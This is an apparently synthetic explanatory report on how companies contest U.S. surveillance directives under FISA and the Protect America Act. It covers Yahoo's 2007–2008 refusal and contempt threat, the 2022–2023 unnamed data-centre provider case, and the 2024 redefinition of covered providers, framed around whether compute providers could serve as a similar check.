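# Company challenges to surveillance orders as a check on government, and whether compute providers could play the same role

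## How a company is ordered to assist surveillance and how it can object

Governments carry out much of their electronic surveillance by ordering private companies to help. Telephone carriers, email services and cloud companies already hold the messages that an intelligence agency wants, so the agency can compel them to hand the messages over instead of intercepting them itself. The orders are usually kept secret from the person under surveillance, so the company is often the only party outside government that could ask a court whether an order is lawful. A few companies have done so in the United States and in Europe, where the United Kingdom has its own system of secret notices.

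The main American power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, without individual warrants, through companies in the United States. Agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, written for NPR. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force remain in effect until they expire. The procedure for contesting them also remains in effect, according to *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service.

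### From certification to directive

Under the original FISA of 1978, the government seeks approval for one target at a time from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), whose members are federal district judges and whose work is mostly secret. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the line or account to be monitored. In 2007 the Bush administration told Congress that individual orders for people abroad took considerable resources and left an "intelligence gap", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Section 702 was the lasting response to that complaint, and it has the court approve a programme of surveillance for foreigners abroad instead of each target.

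The process starts when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the FISA Court, normally once a year, under oath and under seal. They attest that they have "targeting" procedures, reasonably designed to reach only people outside the country and to keep out purely domestic messages, and "minimisation" procedures, which limit what the agencies may keep and pass on about Americans. They must also attest that a significant purpose of the collection is to obtain foreign intelligence and that it involves the help of a communications company. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the formal text of Section 702, does not require the certification to identify the premises or facilities where the collection will take place.

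The court has 30 days to review these papers. The judge checks that the certification is complete and that the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If the judge finds a problem, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop, though it can keep collecting while it appeals. In an emergency, the two officials may let collection begin before they file, but they must file within 7 days.

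The government chooses individual targets itself under the approved procedures, and the judge does not approve each one. Given the numbers McDaniel reports, a judge probably could not examine them individually.

Once the court has approved the certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can issue directives, which are written orders to particular providers. A provider is a company that carries, stores or processes other people's communications or data. The statute calls it an "electronic communication service provider", a category that Congress widened in 2024. The provider must immediately give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. No judge reviews a directive unless the provider objects to it or refuses to obey.

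### The terms on which companies comply

The provider must help in a way that keeps the collection secret, and any records it keeps of its help must follow security rules the government approves. The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* permits companies under a secrecy duty to publish certain information about the orders they receive, but a provider cannot warn the customer whose messages it is handing over.

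In return, the government pays the provider for its assistance at the prevailing rate. The provider also gets liability protection, which means nobody can sue it for complying with a directive, even if a court later finds the surveillance unlawful. American law otherwise lets customers sue a provider that improperly discloses their messages or records, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A provider that objects has to find lawyers who can work on a secret case, and Section 702 does not provide for paying them. Providers therefore have a financial incentive to comply, and one that objects probably has some other reason, such as its reputation or its managers' principles.

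### How a provider objects

The statute lays down a short timetable for a provider that wants to contest a directive:

1. The provider files a petition under seal, asking the FISA Court to modify the directive or set it aside.
2. The presiding judge assigns the petition to one of the court's judges within 24 hours.
3. That judge screens the petition within 5 days of the assignment. If it contains no argument with a footing in existing law, and no serious argument for changing the law, the judge denies it at once and orders the provider to comply.
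4. A petition that survives the screening gets full ("plenary") review. The judge must affirm, modify or set aside the directive within 30 days of the assignment, with written reasons.
5. Either side may appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (the Court of Review), and the loser there may ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The judge can grant the petition only after finding that the directive fails to meet the requirements of Section 702 or is "otherwise unlawful", a phrase broad enough to allow constitutional arguments. Judges can extend the time limits for good cause if national security permits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022) suggests that the timetable is workable. In that case the judge ordered full review, received written arguments from both sides, held a hearing and still ruled within the 30 days.

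The directive stays in full effect after the company files a petition, unless the judge expressly changes it or sets it aside. While the petition is pending, the company is supposed to keep helping with surveillance it believes is illegal.

A company can also get a directive before the court by refusing to comply. The Attorney General may then petition the FISA Court for an order compelling it to do so. The presiding judge again has 24 hours to assign the case, and the assigned judge has 30 days to decide it. The judge must order compliance if the directive meets the requirements of the section and is otherwise lawful, so the legal question is much the same as when the company petitions.

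A provider that refuses a Section 702 directive breaks a legal duty, but the section sets no separate penalty for that refusal. The provider risks punishment for contempt of court only if it disobeys a judge's order to comply. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), the government then asks the judge who made the order to require the company to justify itself, and the judge hears the matter in private. If the company cannot justify its refusal, the judge may make any order that seems necessary to force compliance and punish the delay. The rule sets no limit on fines.

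Appeals move more slowly. The statute sets no deadline for the Court of Review to decide a provider's case, and requires only that proceedings be as quick as possible. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Rules of Procedure* (2018) give the losing side 30 days to file notice of appeal and then 28 days to file its main brief. The other side has 28 days to answer, and the appellant has 14 more to reply. These periods add up to 100 days if used in full, although the court may shorten them. With the 31 days that the first round can take, the total is 131 days, more than a third of a one-year authorisation. The appeal does not by itself pause anything, and a provider that wants a pause must ordinarily ask the FISA Court before asking the Court of Review.

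The company may also have to argue without seeing everything the government files. If the government asks, the judge must read its classified filings without showing them to the company. The company ordinarily gets an unclassified or redacted version, which must at least make the government's legal arguments clear. That may be enough for a dispute about what the statute means, but it makes it harder to argue that the surveillance is broader in practice than the government admits, because the facts that would prove it may be in the part the company cannot read.

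### Why the company is usually the only possible objector

A person under surveillance does not know about it and so cannot complain. People who merely suspect surveillance have trouble establishing standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, which normally requires an injury of one's own. In American federal courts, the injury must be concrete, either present or imminent, and traceable to the challenged conduct, and a favourable ruling must be able to remedy it.

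The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists, human rights researchers and organisations whose work involved sensitive calls and emails with people abroad. They sued on the day the section became law, arguing that the government would very likely pick up some of their conversations and that this risk was already forcing them to take burdensome precautions, such as planning trips to discuss in person what they no longer dared to say by telephone. A federal appeals court accepted both arguments, but the Supreme Court rejected them by five votes to four.

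Writing for the majority, Justice Samuel Alito held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He found that the plaintiffs' fear rested on five guesses: that the government would target their foreign contacts, that it would use Section 702 rather than another power, that the FISA Court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that the plaintiffs would be parties to the intercepted conversations. He added that people could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come.

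Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the harm was about as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense. One plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay, had stated that before 2008 the government intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients. The majority replied that this had happened under the older FISA powers, so it was not evidence about the new one.

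Breyer's argument about probabilities seems stronger, but a footnote by Alito matters more for later challengers. At the hearing, someone had suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs. Alito rejected the idea. He wrote that the plaintiffs had to prove their own standing, and that private disclosure would let a terrorist find out whether he was a target by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the court dismissed it. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove a fact that the government had no duty to reveal and that a provider must keep secret.

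The plaintiffs objected that if they lacked standing, nobody could ever test the law in court. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the absence of any other plaintiff is no reason to find standing, and that in any case there were other ways to get judicial review. The FISA Court reviews the government's certifications and procedures. If the government wants to use information from Section 702 surveillance against someone in legal proceedings, it must notify that person, who may then contest the collection. Any provider that receives a directive may also challenge it before the FISA Court. The majority pointed out that a provider had already brought such a challenge under an earlier statute. In that 2008 case, brought by Yahoo, the Court of Review accepted that the company had standing but upheld the directives.

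These routes are far from equal. Providers take no part when the FISA Court reviews a certification, and only the government may appeal the result. The court can appoint an outside lawyer, an *amicus curiae*, to argue a difficult point, but that lawyer has received no directive and so cannot challenge one. People receive notice only after the surveillance has happened, and only if the government chooses to use the results against them in legal proceedings. Most foreigners abroad will never receive notice, and the majority doubted that they would have a Fourth Amendment claim. *Supreme Court Finds No Standing to Challenge FISA/FAA Directives*, published by the law firm ZwillGen after the ruling, concluded that only the companies that must assist can challenge the surveillance at the time of the order.

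### Compute and compute reporting

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Chipmakers design or sell those chips, and cloud operators rent out computing power in their data centres. A cloud operator that serves the public can already receive a Section 702 directive for the communications on its machines. Compute reporting is a separate legal duty to tell a government who holds or uses large amounts of compute, where it is, or what it is for. It is comparable to a surveillance order in that a private company would hold the information the state wants.

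## Yahoo's refusal of 2007–2008

The case that the Supreme Court cited in *Clapper* began in November 2007, when Yahoo, then one of the largest email companies in the United States, refused to carry out surveillance directives. Yahoo contested them in the FISA Court and then the Court of Review until August 2008, and lost in both. The government has since declassified much of the record, so readers can see in unusual detail how a company's objection fares in these courts.

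The directives came under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Congress passed in August 2007 and replaced with Section 702 the following July. Chief Judge Selya's opinion for the Court of Review, *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc.* (2008), explains that the Act allowed the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be abroad, for up to a year, and to direct companies to help. The Act was looser than Section 702 because officials could target Americans abroad as well as foreigners, and did not need the FISA Court's approval before issuing directives. The FISA Court reviewed only whether the government's procedures were reasonably designed to keep the collection outside the legal definition of "electronic surveillance", and could reject them only for clear error.

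### The refusal and its reasons

After meeting Yahoo's lawyers, government officials expected the company to refuse any directives that came without a court order. Matthew Olsen, a senior Justice Department lawyer, described what followed in *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), which he signed in May 2008 and the government released six years later. The government served the directives on 8 November 2007, and Yahoo's outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, whose later firm ZwillGen published the comment on *Clapper*, sent a refusal the same day.

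His letter gave several reasons. The directives could cover messages from Americans who were abroad, or at home and writing to someone abroad, and no judge had approved collecting them. The court's review under the Act was too narrow, and it could come months after a company had to start complying. The Act also required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, but Yahoo thought the Constitution might require it to be the primary purpose.

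Yahoo's last reason was its own risk of being sued. The Act protected companies from lawsuits, but it was due to expire in February 2008, while a directive could run for a year. Yahoo feared that its protection would end before a directive did, and customers were already suing telephone companies over their alleged part in other warrantless surveillance. A court order would carry its own immunity, so Yahoo had a financial reason to make the government go to court, in addition to any concern for its customers. The FISA Court later held that the Act's immunity lasted as long as the directives did, which removed that reason for any company that received a directive afterwards.

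The government had expected Yahoo to file its own petition. Yahoo instead declined to comply, and on 21 November the government asked the FISA Court to compel it. Every other company that had received directives under the Act complied, according to a brief released with the Department of Justice's *The United States' Response to the Court's March 14, 2016 Order* (2016).

### Five months in the FISA Court

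The government first argued that Yahoo could not object on its customers' behalf, because the Fourth Amendment protects each person's own privacy and one person cannot assert another's right. It relied on a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court had refused to let a bank assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The Act required the judge to enforce a directive that was "otherwise lawful", but the government read this to mean lawful with respect to Yahoo, which had not claimed any violation of its own rights. It added that a judge could not assess a customer's privacy without facts about that customer, and that anyone the government prosecuted with the evidence could object then.

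The case then slowed, largely because of the government. In December 2007 the government gave the judge, Reggie Walton, a classified appendix with the certifications and procedures behind the directives. It then amended those documents without properly telling the court. One amendment, dated 14 December, let the CIA receive "raw take", which is communications collected by the National Security Agency (NSA) from which nobody had yet removed information about Americans. Other amendments gave the FBI a role. In February 2008 Walton asked whether the appendix was complete and up to date, and the Department of Justice said it was not.

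Yahoo never saw either version of the appendix. Its lawyers held security clearances and asked for copies with the most sensitive parts removed, but the government replied that the Act gave it an unqualified right to show the material to the judge alone. Yahoo also asked for a secret FISA Court opinion of 15 January 2008, which the government was citing as evidence that its targeting procedures were reasonable. Failing that, it asked the judge to strike the part of the government's brief that relied on the opinion. Judge Walton denied Yahoo access to both documents on 28 February. Yahoo therefore had to argue that the surveillance was unreasonable without having read the rules for conducting it, and it could not answer the opinion the government was using against it.

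Meanwhile, most of the Protect America Act had expired on 16 February 2008, and Yahoo argued that the court had therefore lost its power to enforce the directives. Judge Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagreed in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc.*, his 98-page opinion of 25 April. Congress had provided that existing directives would stay in effect until they expired, and that the Act's provisions would still govern collection under them. He read this to include the provision on enforcement. On Yahoo's reading, the court would have no power over a company that had never complied but would keep its power over one that had, which he thought Congress could not have intended. His reasoning became newly important when Section 702 lapsed in 2026.

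The judge ruled that Yahoo could raise its customers' rights but that the directives did not violate them. He called the Act "hardly a model of legislative clarity or precision" and complained that the government's "missteps" had greatly delayed the case. He also relied on assumptions about how the government operated and ordered it to tell him if they changed, according to a Georgetown Law summary.

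Yahoo's lawyer, Zwillinger, read a redacted copy of this ruling at the Justice Department on 29 April. He was told not to take notes on page 70, which, he later wrote, bore directly on the kinds of help Yahoo was supposed to give. Yahoo itself could not read the opinion until 5 May, and the government wanted to know by six o'clock that evening whether Yahoo would comply.

### The stay and the fine

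Yahoo appealed on 5 May and asked Judge Walton the next day for a stay, a pause in the order while the appeal was pending. It argued that the harm could not be undone once officials had read private messages. The government had already waited five months, and it had emergency powers under the older law for urgent cases. Yahoo also thought it had a good chance of winning. In 2002 the Court of Review had upheld surveillance under the original FISA in *In re Sealed Case*, citing six safeguards, and Yahoo counted three that Congress had left out of the new Act: prior approval by a judge, probable cause that the target was using the particular account, and a showing that ordinary methods would not work.

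The government opposed the stay. In a classified *Declaration* to the court, McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, explained why he thought the court should refuse it. On 9 May the government also asked the judge to hold Yahoo in contempt if he denied the stay and the company had not begun complying within 24 hours. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 for each further day of refusal, doubling each week.

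A week at the starting rate costs $1.75 million. Because the rate doubles weekly, the total after *n* full weeks is $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1):

| Week of refusal | Fine per day | Fine for that week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $3.5 million | $5.25 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $7 million | $12.25 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $14 million | $26.25 million |
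| 8 | $32 million | $224 million | $446.25 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $3.58 billion | $7.17 billion |

Yahoo could perhaps have paid the $26.25 million in fines for four weeks. Eight weeks would have cost $446.25 million, and twelve weeks about its entire 2008 revenue, which the NZ Herald put at $7.2 billion. By the time the Court of Review ruled, 15 weeks after the government filed the motion, the total would have passed $28 billion, so the company could not have kept refusing until its appeal ended.

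The Justice Department later defended the motion by saying it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost, and still refused to obey. That defense is fair but incomplete. The motion also allowed for Yahoo's argument that a company is not in contempt while a judge is considering its request for a stay, since the fine would start only after the judge refused the stay. But it left Yahoo no practical way to keep its customers' messages private while a higher court decided whether the Constitution protected them.

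Judge Walton denied the stay the same day. Yahoo received his order on 12 May and began surveillance that day, starting with accounts that the government had marked as priorities. Two days later Yahoo (2014) reported to the court that it had begun surveillance of every account on the government's list that matched one on its system. It had refused to comply for just over six months. The court's docket, released as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* (2014), lists the contempt motion but no order granting it, so Yahoo seems never to have paid a fine. On 16 May Yahoo also asked the Court of Review for a stay, but the judges deferred the request and dismissed it as moot when they decided the appeal.

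### Why Yahoo could raise its customers' rights

The Court of Review decided the appeal on 22 August 2008. It first agreed with Judge Walton that Yahoo had standing to assert its customers' rights.

Selya conceded that this sounded odd, because people ordinarily cannot sue over someone else's rights. He reasoned that Yahoo had an injury of its own, as the Constitution requires, because the directives burdened it with carrying out surveillance of its customers and the court could lift that burden. The bar on raising other people's rights is a separate rule that judges developed as a matter of prudence, and Congress can relax it.

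He found that Congress had done so, because the Protect America Act allowed a company to "challenge the legality" of a directive and did not limit the grounds. A directive that violates a customer's rights is illegal even if it doesn't violate the company's own, so the company could object to it on that basis. Yahoo could do this even though it had waited for the government to sue, because its answer to the government's motion served the same purpose as a petition.

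This part of the ruling is the most useful to later companies, but it depends on the wording of a statute. The court did not hold that a company can always assert its customers' rights. Section 702 also lets a provider challenge a directive as unlawful, so the reasoning very likely applies there too. A company compelled to hand over information under a law without that right would face the older rule about banks that the government had cited.

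### Why the court looked only at how the Act was applied

Yahoo presented its case as a "facial" challenge, an attack on the Act itself regardless of how the government used it. Because the government had already applied the Act to Yahoo and there was a detailed record, the court treated the case as an "as-applied" challenge, which concerns one particular use. Yahoo therefore had to show that the surveillance was unconstitutional as the government was carrying it out, not just that the Act could in theory be abused.

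The choice hurt Yahoo because it had built its case on the text of the Act, the only thing it could read in full. The judges could now count protections that the government had adopted but the Act did not require, and many of the details were in the classified appendix. A facial challenge might well have failed too, because, as the court described the test, a single constitutional use is enough to save a statute.

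In a July 2008 letter to the court, Yahoo (2014) also pointed out that a company could challenge a directive but not the later requests that named particular accounts. Even if the judges thought it too early to decide how the surveillance might affect Americans, they would have no better time to do so, because the company could not bring another challenge when an American's account came up.

The court had already faced a version of this problem. At oral argument, Yahoo described a kind of information that the directives would let the government demand. The released documents still conceal what it was. The Department of Justice (2014) replied that Yahoo had raised the point too late and that the government had not asked the company for such information about any American. The judges agreed that the mere possibility of such a demand could not make the directives unconstitutional. But they ordered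 the government to notify Yahoo promptly if it obtained the information from the company, so that Yahoo could object then. This order was the only concrete thing Yahoo won for its customers, and it partly addresses the complaint in Yahoo's letter.

### The exception to the warrant requirement

Yahoo's main constitutional argument was that the government needed a warrant. The Supreme Court had never decided whether foreign intelligence surveillance requires one, and had expressly left the question open in 1972.

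The Court of Review reasoned from the Supreme Court's "special needs" decisions. These had allowed searches without a warrant, such as drug tests of school athletes and railway workers, where the purpose went beyond ordinary law enforcement and requiring a warrant would seriously interfere with it. Selya thought both conditions held here. The government wanted intelligence about foreign threats, and he saw a high probability that it would lose information that was available only briefly if it had to wait for warrants.

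Yahoo's fallback argument was that any exception should apply only where foreign intelligence was the primary purpose of the surveillance. A federal appeals court had taken that view in 1980. The Court of Review had rejected it in 2002, because terrorism is a crime as well as a security threat and investigators cannot neatly separate the two purposes. In Yahoo's case, the court asked only whether the programme as a whole had some legitimate aim beyond ordinary crime control.

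The court recognised an exception for surveillance conducted for national security purposes and directed at foreign powers or their agents whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. The Act did not require a target to be a foreign power or its agent. The government had added that limit in its certifications, so even at this stage the ruling relied on documents that Yahoo had not read.

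### The test of reasonableness

Surveillance without a warrant must still be reasonable. The court weighed the government's interest against the intrusion, taking into account the protections in place and all the other circumstances. It treated national security as an interest of the highest order, so Yahoo had to show that the protections were inadequate.

Yahoo again relied on the six safeguards from the court's 2002 decision, the argument on which it had based its hopes for a stay. The court rejected this argument, explaining that it had never meant the safeguards as a checklist. They had been relevant in the 2002 case, and procedures that resemble a warrant are easier to uphold, but no single element was essential.

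The judges then counted at least five protections:

- Targeting procedures, under which the government checked whether a target had entered the United States. If so, it had to stop, destroy what it had collected since then (with limited exceptions) and report the incident within 72 hours.
- Minimisation procedures, almost identical to those under the original FISA.
- A procedure to ensure that foreign intelligence was a significant purpose of the surveillance.
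- Section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. It required the Attorney General to find probable cause, in each case, that the target was a foreign power or its agent.
- "Linking procedures", which tied the accounts under surveillance to people whom the government reasonably believed to be overseas and who were otherwise proper targets.

The court relied mostly on the linking procedures and the executive order. It accepted the linking procedures as a substitute for naming what the government will search, as a warrant must, and the executive order supplied the requirement of probable cause. Defence Department rules added a written statement of facts, a showing of necessity and a 90-day limit. According to the government, the NSA typically sent the Attorney General two or three pages on each target, and Justice Department lawyers followed up with a memorandum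 and an oral briefing.

Yahoo argued that officials who answer only to themselves may abuse their discretion. The Court of Review replied that the same risk exists with warrants, where judges presume that officials act in good faith unless somebody shows otherwise, and that it should presume the same here. This seems the weakest step in the opinion, because a judge examines a warrant application before the search, whereas nobody outside the executive branch had looked at the individual targets in this case. Yahoo, the only opponent in court, could not read the procedures. The FISA Court had also just criticised the government for changing those procedures without properly informing the court. The Court of Review noted the amendments in a footnote but did not discuss the episode.

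One of Yahoo's arguments rested on facts it knew firsthand. Some of the accounts on the government's first list were closed or had never existed, and Yahoo took this as a sign that the government was making mistakes. Most of its account holders were Americans, so a mistaken address could easily expose one of them. The court called this argument "gossamer strands of speculation and surmise". It reasoned that a nonexistent account cannot be harmed, and that a target might have closed an account after the government chose it but before surveillance began. These are sensible answers to Yahoo's examples, but they do not show how often the government picked the wrong live account, which Yahoo had no means of finding out.

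The court also worried that the executive order's definition of an agent of a foreign power, taken literally, could include an American who did clerical work for a foreign government. It did not pursue the concern because McConnell's sworn description of the actual targets was inconsistent with so broad a reading.

The remaining issue was the Americans whose messages the government would collect because they corresponded with a target. The court held that this incidental collection is lawful if the surveillance of the target is lawful. It added that the government "assures us that it does not maintain a database" of incidentally collected information from Americans who were not targets, and that there was no evidence to the contrary.

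The filings released in 2016 make that assurance look less comforting. They show that the CIA had permission from December 2007, eight months before the ruling, to receive unminimised communications, which would naturally include messages to and from Americans. The assurance may still have been true if the government meant only that it kept no separate database of Americans' messages, even if many such messages sat among the unminimised material at two agencies. An opponent who had read the procedures could have asked what the government meant. Yahoo had not seen the amended rules when it told the judges that it had no quarrel with minimisation.

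### What the case changed

Six days after winning the April ruling, the government asked Judge Walton for permission to tell other providers about it. He agreed on condition that the government did not name Yahoo, and warned it to describe the ruling accurately because the companies would not be able to check. Another judge later allowed the companies to read a redacted copy if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Yahoo said the government wanted to persuade other companies to comply without bringing their own challenges. The government did not state that aim in its motion, but a company thinking of refusing would have noticed that another had tried and lost.

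The Court of Review's decision gave the government a precedent from the highest court that had considered the question, and Yahoo did not ask the Supreme Court to review it. The precedent has limits. Selya cautioned that the court was not endorsing "broad-based, indiscriminate executive power", and the court expressly did not consider whether the government could target a foreigner to listen to an American. The court also upheld one set of procedures under a law that had already expired.

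The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has argued that Section 702 contains many of the protections that the court found important, and more. Congress passed the new law six weeks before the August ruling, so the ruling cannot have inspired those protections. Yahoo's briefs may still have influenced the law, though it is unclear how much. Staff of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked for the briefs while they were considering changes to FISA, and the FISA Court let the government provide them with Yahoo's name removed.

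The Court of Review published an unclassified version of its opinion on 15 January 2009, which revealed that a provider had objected and lost but did not name it. Yahoo's name stayed secret until June 2013, when, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, the company asked the FISA Court to publish the record, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*. Any credit Yahoo earned with its customers for refusing therefore came more than five years later.

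On 11 September 2014 more than 1,500 pages followed, including further parts of the August 2008 opinion, a redacted version of Judge Walton's ruling, many of the briefs, the contempt motion and Yahoo's report on its compliance. The government added a transcript of the oral argument that November. Yahoo kept pressing for the remaining FISA Court filings and published them on 9 May 2016, eight years after Judge Walton refused the stay.

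## The unnamed provider of 2022–2023 and the wider definition of 2024

Yahoo challenged its directives on constitutional grounds and lost. In 2022 another company, whose name the government still withholds, contested a Section 702 directive on a much narrower ground, arguing that, for one of its services, it was not the kind of business the statute lets the government compel. The FISA Court agreed that year, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. In April 2024 Congress rewrote the definition the company had relied on.

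### The directive and the definition

The government issued the directive under certifications that the FISA Court approved on 21 April 2022. The company had to help collect information from "selectors", such as email addresses, that the government would name from time to time. The company accepted that it had to assist with one of its two categories of services and asked the court to exempt the other. The government said it "might in the future" name selectors of a kind redacted in the published opinion, so the company was apparently objecting to a demand that the government had not yet made.

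Only an electronic communication service provider (ECSP) can receive a directive. The statute then listed five kinds, which Judge Rudolph Contreras set out in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022):

- (A) a telecommunications carrier, such as a telephone company;
- (B) a provider of "electronic communication service", which another statute defines as "any service which provides to users thereof the ability to send or receive" communications;
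- (C) a provider of "remote computing service", meaning computer storage or processing sold to the public over a communications system;
- (D) "any other communication service provider who has access to wire or electronic communications", either in transit or in storage;
- (E) an officer, employee or agent of any of these.

The company first argued that a court must apply this definition to each service separately. Many large technology companies run at least one service that plainly qualifies, so if one qualifying service were enough, a directive could reach everything else they sell. The government does not seem to have disputed this service-by-service approach, and Contreras adopted it. He cited earlier decisions on the wording in part (B), including *Hately v. Watts* (2019), in which a federal appeals court explained that a company that offers email is not necessarily acting as a communication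 service when it provides its other products.

The company also litigated under better conditions than Yahoo had. It asked to see more of the secret opinion approving the certifications, and after the judge ordered the government to respond, the government handed over further portions. The government did not contest the company's sworn account of how its services worked. Contreras chose not to appoint an outside adviser, partly because he had to rule within 30 days and nobody could have prepared in that time. He also thought the company's own lawyers were fully capable, and they apparently included one from the court's panel of advisers. A company is probably in a stronger position in these courts when the dispute is about its own product, because it then knows the decisive facts, which Yahoo did not.

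### Whether the service lets people communicate

The government relied mainly on part (B), which covers providers of services that let users send or receive messages. Some judges had read that part broadly. In 2018 a federal court in Washington treated the cruise line Royal Caribbean as such a provider because it gave passengers internet access over wifi. The same year, the court took a similar view of Airbnb, whose customers could message one another through its website. Neither company is mainly a communications business, so the government had some basis for arguing that the definition extends well beyond telephone and email companies.

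Contreras replied that the cases the government cited did not support its argument. In the cases where courts had found a communication service, the business connected people to the internet, routed or stored their messages, or placed calls for them. This company had "a much more limited role", though the details are blacked out. He thought decisions about mobile phones were a closer comparison. A federal appeals court had held in *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012) that a phone does not provide a communication service just because it enables its owner to use one. The network provides the service, and the phone is equipment for reaching it.

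Press reports later suggested that the disputed service was a data centre. An email company may keep its servers in a data centre that somebody else owns. The email company gives people the ability to send messages, while the data centre's owner keeps the servers running.

Contreras also looked at other laws that apply to providers of this kind. For example, providers must report child sexual abuse images, and may disclose a message in an emergency when someone is in danger. He found that some of these laws rest on an assumption about the provider, which is redacted in the published text. Most likely he meant the assumption that a provider can see what its customers send, and that this company could not.

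The government appealed, and three judges of the Court of Review upheld the ruling in 2023. They reviewed many of the same precedents, including cases about car companies and cruise ships whose communication services were secondary to their main business. According to ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), the judges accepted that new technology would bring new kinds of business within part (B). The central question was still whether the specific service gives its own users the ability to send or receive communications, and the judges had no doubt that this one did not.

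### Whether the company had "access"

The government's fallback argument was that the company fell under part (D), which covers any "other communication service provider" with access to communications. Contreras first considered whether the company was a communication service provider. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so he held that a business under part (D) must provide a communication service in much the same way as those in parts (A) to (C). He found that this company did not.

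On this reading, part (D) could still cover some businesses that part (C) does not. Contreras gave the example of a business that sells computer storage or processing only to particular types of customer. Part (C) would not cover it because it doesn't serve the public, but part (D) probably would. A cloud operator that rents its machines only to selected customers could therefore probably have received a directive even under the old definition.

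The two sides also disagreed about what "access" means. The government wanted the ordinary meaning, which includes the opportunity to get at something. The narrower meaning came from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a computer crime law. The Supreme Court read "access" there in its computing sense, as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. The difference could be decisive for a data centre, whose staff can walk up to a customer's server and unplug it but may have no password to read anything on it.

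Contreras was not sure that the computing sense of "access" belonged in Section 702. He reasoned that a law that punishes access must mean actual entry, since a person who could enter a building but doesn't has not trespassed. But people also say that a colleague "has access to the database" before he has logged in. Contreras left the question open because he thought the company lacked the access that part (D) requires in any case. The Court of Review settled it by adopting the computing sense.

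Both courts cited other surveillance laws in which Congress had defined more broadly who must help. The examples are redacted, but ZwillGen points to sections of the original FISA that let a judge order any "specified person" to assist. Under those sections the government can call on almost anyone, but only after a judge has approved the target. Section 702 doesn't require that approval and, as the courts read it, let the government compel a smaller group of companies.

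### Whether the courts asked Congress to act

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court removed the disputed service from the directive and left the rest in force. The company apparently still had to help the government determine whether a particular selector fell under the reduced directive. Contreras acknowledged the government's claim that it needed this assistance to obtain "critical foreign intelligence", but held that this could not change what the statute meant. If the government thought directives should reach further, he wrote, "its recourse is with Congress". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Court of Review similarly noted that Congress could update the law for the modern internet.

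Officials later made these remarks sound like a request. Attorney General Merrick Garland told senators that the FISA Court had identified "a need for a legislative fix". Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the court had instructed Congress to close a loophole. Contreras's sentence does not support that, because he told the government that Congress was the place to take its argument and gave no opinion on whether Congress should accept it.

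### What is known about the company

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023) made the case public on 23 August 2023 in *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, which included both opinions with the company's name and the nature of its services redacted. *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, cited the discussions of phones and of "access" and suggested that the company might be carrying encrypted messages it could not read.

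In April 2024 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the service was a data centre for cloud computing. The judges had found that it did not itself let users send or receive messages, according to a summary of the report in NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. Warner came close to confirming this in the Senate when he described how networks meet in data centres and said that an entity controlling "one of those new enterprises" had successfully objected that it did not fit the definition.

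The published opinion also shows that the government told Contreras it was not relying on part (C), which covers providers of storage or processing to the public. A cloud operator that rents computing power to any paying customer would easily fit part (C). The disputed service was therefore probably something more basic, such as colocation, in which customers install their own servers in a building that the operator powers, cools and guards. The government has not confirmed this, and was still keeping the type of provider classified in January 2026.

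### How Congress changed the definition

The first attempt to reverse the ruling came within four months of its publication. In December 2023 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have changed part (D) to cover "any service provider" with access to communications or to the equipment that carries or stores them. Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo, and his colleague Steve Lane wrote one of the first detailed criticisms, ZwillGen's *House Intelligence Committee FISA "Reform" Bill* (2023). They wrote that the new wording would effectively overrule the two decisions and restore a broad assistance provision that Congress had rejected when it wrote Section 702. That provision came from the Protect America Act, the law behind Yahoo's directives.

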